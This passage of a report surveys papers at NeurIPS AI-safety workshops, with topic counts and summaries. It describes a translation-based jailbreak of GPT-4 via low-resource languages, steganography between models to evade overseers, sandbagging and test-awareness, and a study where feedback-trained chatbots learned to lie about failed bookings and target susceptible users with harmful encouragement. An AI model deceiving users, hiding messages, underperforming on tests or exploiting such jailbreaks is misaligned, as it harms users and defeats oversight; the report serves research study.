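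But Clune did not dismiss the dangers. He, Bengio, Song and others had written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. His published work suggests that he would answer yes to the panel's question, provided that much more is spent on safety.

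## What the accepted papers studied

Hundreds of researchers chose the subjects of the accepted papers, while a few organisers wrote the calls and picked the speakers. The table sorts the papers into five groups devised for this report, based mostly on titles. NeurIPS published abstracts for SoLaR 2023, but its pages for SoLaR 2024 and Safe Generative AI give only titles and authors.

| Subject | SoLaR 2023 | SoLaR 2024 | Safe Generative AI |
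|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and the behaviour of advanced systems | 14 (23%) | 18 (25%) | 19 (11%) |
| Near-term harms | 17 (28%) | 18 (25%) | 37 (22%) |
| Attacks, defences and misuse | 9 (15%) | 13 (18%) | 71 (42%) |
| Reliability and interpretability | 16 (27%) | 12 (17%) | 43 (25%) |
| Governance, law and philosophy | 4 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 60 | 71 | 171 |

Many papers could go in more than one group. Here, privacy and copyright count as near-term harms, lying and deception count as alignment, and unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge or data) counts as a defence. The reliability group also includes a few papers that didn't fit any group, such as one that used language models to rate the prestige of occupations.

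The classification of some papers is debatable. "Localizing Lying in Llama" (2023), which uses interpretability methods to study dishonesty, counts as alignment. "The Empty Signifier Problem" (2023), which asks what people mean by "alignment", counts as philosophy. A 2024 paper on the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI is under near-term harms because it measures copyright violation, but it could equally go under law.

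Attacks and defences was the largest group at Safe Generative AI, with 71 papers, and would still be the largest without the 13 that have "unlearning" in their titles. Alignment's share of the papers was less than half what it was at either SoLaR workshop, although the invited speakers leaned towards alignment. SoLaR's papers were spread much more evenly across topics. In 2023, near-term harms had only one more paper than reliability, so reclassifying a single paper could produce a tie.

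At both SoLaR meetings, most papers on near-term harms were about bias, culture or language, while about half of those at Safe Generative AI were about privacy, memorised training data or copyright.

In 2023, many of SoLaR's alignment papers proposed better ways to train models on human preferences. By 2024, more of them were about what models might do on their own, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability).

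These counts show roughly what each workshop's audience could see on the day. The programmes don't list rejected papers, so the counts can't be used to separate what authors wanted to study from what reviewers liked. A short report of early results also counts as much as a year's work. Small teams can shift the totals too. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter worked on three of the 18 alignment papers at SoLaR 2024, and one group of five people wrote two of the ten governance papers, both on liability for AI agents.

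### Spotlights, orals and repeat appearances

Organisers singled out 31 papers across the three workshops:

| Subject | SoLaR 2023 spotlights | SoLaR 2024 spotlights | Safe Generative AI orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and the behaviour of advanced systems | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Near-term harms | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks, defences and misuse | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Reliability and interpretability | 4 | 1 | 1 |
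| Governance, law and philosophy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 9 |

At SoLaR 2023, alignment made up 31% of the spotlights and 20% of the other papers, while near-term harms made up 19% of the spotlights and 32% of the other papers. In 2024, half of SoLaR's spotlights were about attacks and defences, compared with 15% of its other papers. The gap was smaller at Safe Generative AI, where 56% of the orals and 41% of the other papers were about attacks and defences.

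No paper on governance, law or philosophy received a spotlight or oral, even though SoLaR had asked for such work. This could be chance, since picking papers at random would produce the same result about one time in ten. It also depends on how the papers are categorized. "Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models", a 2023 spotlight, makes an argument about releasing models openly but is counted here as misuse rather than governance.

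Most of SoLaR's 2023 spotlights appeared only as posters. Three also had five-minute talks: the best paper, a study of how an assistant might learn a group's unstated norms, and a dataset of subtle misogyny. In 2024 all six spotlights had ten-minute talks, according to SoLaR's programme. Safe Generative AI also gave each of its nine orals ten minutes.

Seven papers were shown at both 2024 workshops. Three were about alignment: how honest models can learn to reward hack, whether AI agents can improve other agents, and how to adjust a model's answers to its user. The other four covered stereotype detection, large-scale manipulation on social media, uncertainty estimates and AI personhood. The personhood paper was the only Safe Generative AI paper in the governance, law and philosophy group.

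An eighth project, which appeared under two titles, studied steganography between language models, meaning messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Models that could do this might coordinate without their overseers noticing.

### Safeguards that failed outside English

SoLaR 2023's best paper is one of the attack papers, but its argument is about inequality. It was chosen over 120 other submissions, according to Brown University's computer science department, where its authors worked. The workshop accepted about half of the submissions.

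In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests. It complied with fewer than 1% of them in English. When they translated the requests into four low-resource languages, which have little available training data, it complied with at least one translation of 79% of the requests. For four widely used languages, the figure was 11%.

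The 79% figure is for an attacker who gets four tries. Zulu, the most effective single language, worked 53% of the time, close to the 56% for a popular English jailbreak that Yong and colleagues used for comparison. The results also depended on how well the model knew the language. In Hmong it refused only 5% of requests, but two-thirds of its answers were unclear, often because it merely identified or translated the text. Its poor command of Hmong provided most of the protection, so a model that learned better Hmong without better safety training could become more dangerous.

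"Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" attributes the model's weaker safeguards in these languages to the "unequal valuation" of languages in safety research. Because training and tests concentrated on English, about 1.2 billion speakers of low-resource languages could use chatbots with less protection, and anyone else could exploit the gap with a translation service. On this account, fairer language coverage would make everyone safer, so the safety and FATE communities have a practical reason to work on the same problem.

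The study does not establish why the safeguards failed, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4. Its percentages are for a model that is now more than three years old. In 2024, SoLaR gave a spotlight to another paper on the subject, "Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI", and Safe Generative AI accepted one on balancing performance and safety across languages.

### Whose preferences a model learns

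RLHF usually combines many people's choices into one set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, a poster at SoLaR 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when those people disagree.

The standard method gives each answer a score, *u*, and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}$$

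A larger gap between the scores makes the choice more predictable. Training finds the scores that best fit people's actual choices, but the formula does not include who made each choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof relies on the fact that the best-fitting scores predict the same total number of wins for each answer, across all its rivals, as it actually received. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

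The paper has a counterexample that is easy to follow with ten raters. The numbers show how much each rater values three possible answers:

| Answer | Six raters | Three raters | One rater | Average value | Wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 5 |

Six of the ten raters prefer A to B, and six prefer A to C, giving A 12 wins. B gets four wins against A and nine against C, for a total of 13. Training therefore scores B highest, even though A has by far the highest average value and would beat either rival in a majority vote.

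Without C, A would beat B by six to four, so including an answer that hardly anyone wants has changed the ranking of the other two. The six raters who like A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B would then drop to seven wins and C would rise to only 11, leaving A on top with 12. Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting, so raters who understood the system could manipulate what a model learns.

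Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot to show who might lose out. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. In this example, a technical flaw in alignment training produces the kind of unequal treatment that FATE researchers study.

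Averaging people's values would fix this example, but simple choices do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If one rater prefers B to A by three points and another prefers A to B by one, B is better on average. If the first gap were one point and the second were three, A would be better, but the raters would make the same choices. Averaging can also give a few people with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

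As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a scoring model that predicts a range of values for each answer. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree. The researchers tested this on data that mixed two instructions, to prefer helpful answers and to prefer harmless ones. On 187 pairs of safe and jailbroken responses, an ordinary scoring model gave the jailbroken response the higher score 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The researchers had made the disagreement in the data unusually severe by using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it under the opposite instruction.

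*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) builds on the voting comparison by treating common RLHF methods as collective decision rules that inherit Borda count's known failures. It also notes that the comparison is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates while a chatbot can produce a vast number of answers, and because the model changes as developers collect more data.

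### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Developers can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, which are cheaper than ratings from paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how such training could go wrong. An earlier version of the paper was a SoLaR 2024 spotlight.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising. They tried four settings:

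- In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this got the best ratings from both groups. The descriptions of susceptible users initially hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained without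 those hints.

A developer could easily miss this, because when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An average over all users can hide serious harm to a small group, which is a familiar problem in fairness research. Here, training had also led the model to single out the users most likely to be hurt.

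The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training mix, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. In the booking setting, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but made it more likely to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

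The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers concede that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic, especially when users asked for advice about harmful actions. The targeting result depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how many do. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

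A milder version of the problem soon reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### A misogyny dataset and a test of self-knowledge

"Subtle Misogyny Detection and Mitigation", a SoLaR 2023 spotlight, introduced Biasly, a dataset of subtitles from North American films. Experts from several disciplines and the annotators themselves helped label misogyny that a search for offensive words would miss. According to the abstract on the NeurIPS page, developers can use the dataset to detect misogyny, rate its severity and train models to rewrite the offending lines. Film dialogue is colloquial but scripted, so a detector trained on it would need further testing before being used on real conversations.

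"Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs", by Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans, tested models' knowledge of themselves. One part covered how a model could or could not influence the world. In the other, models had to judge whether a text probably came from their training, testing or everyday use. Only the most capable models of 2023 did better than chance. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score on the first part by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the second.

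One concern was that a model able to recognise a test could behave well only while being tested. SoLaR 2024 included another benchmark of models' awareness and two posters on the related problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.
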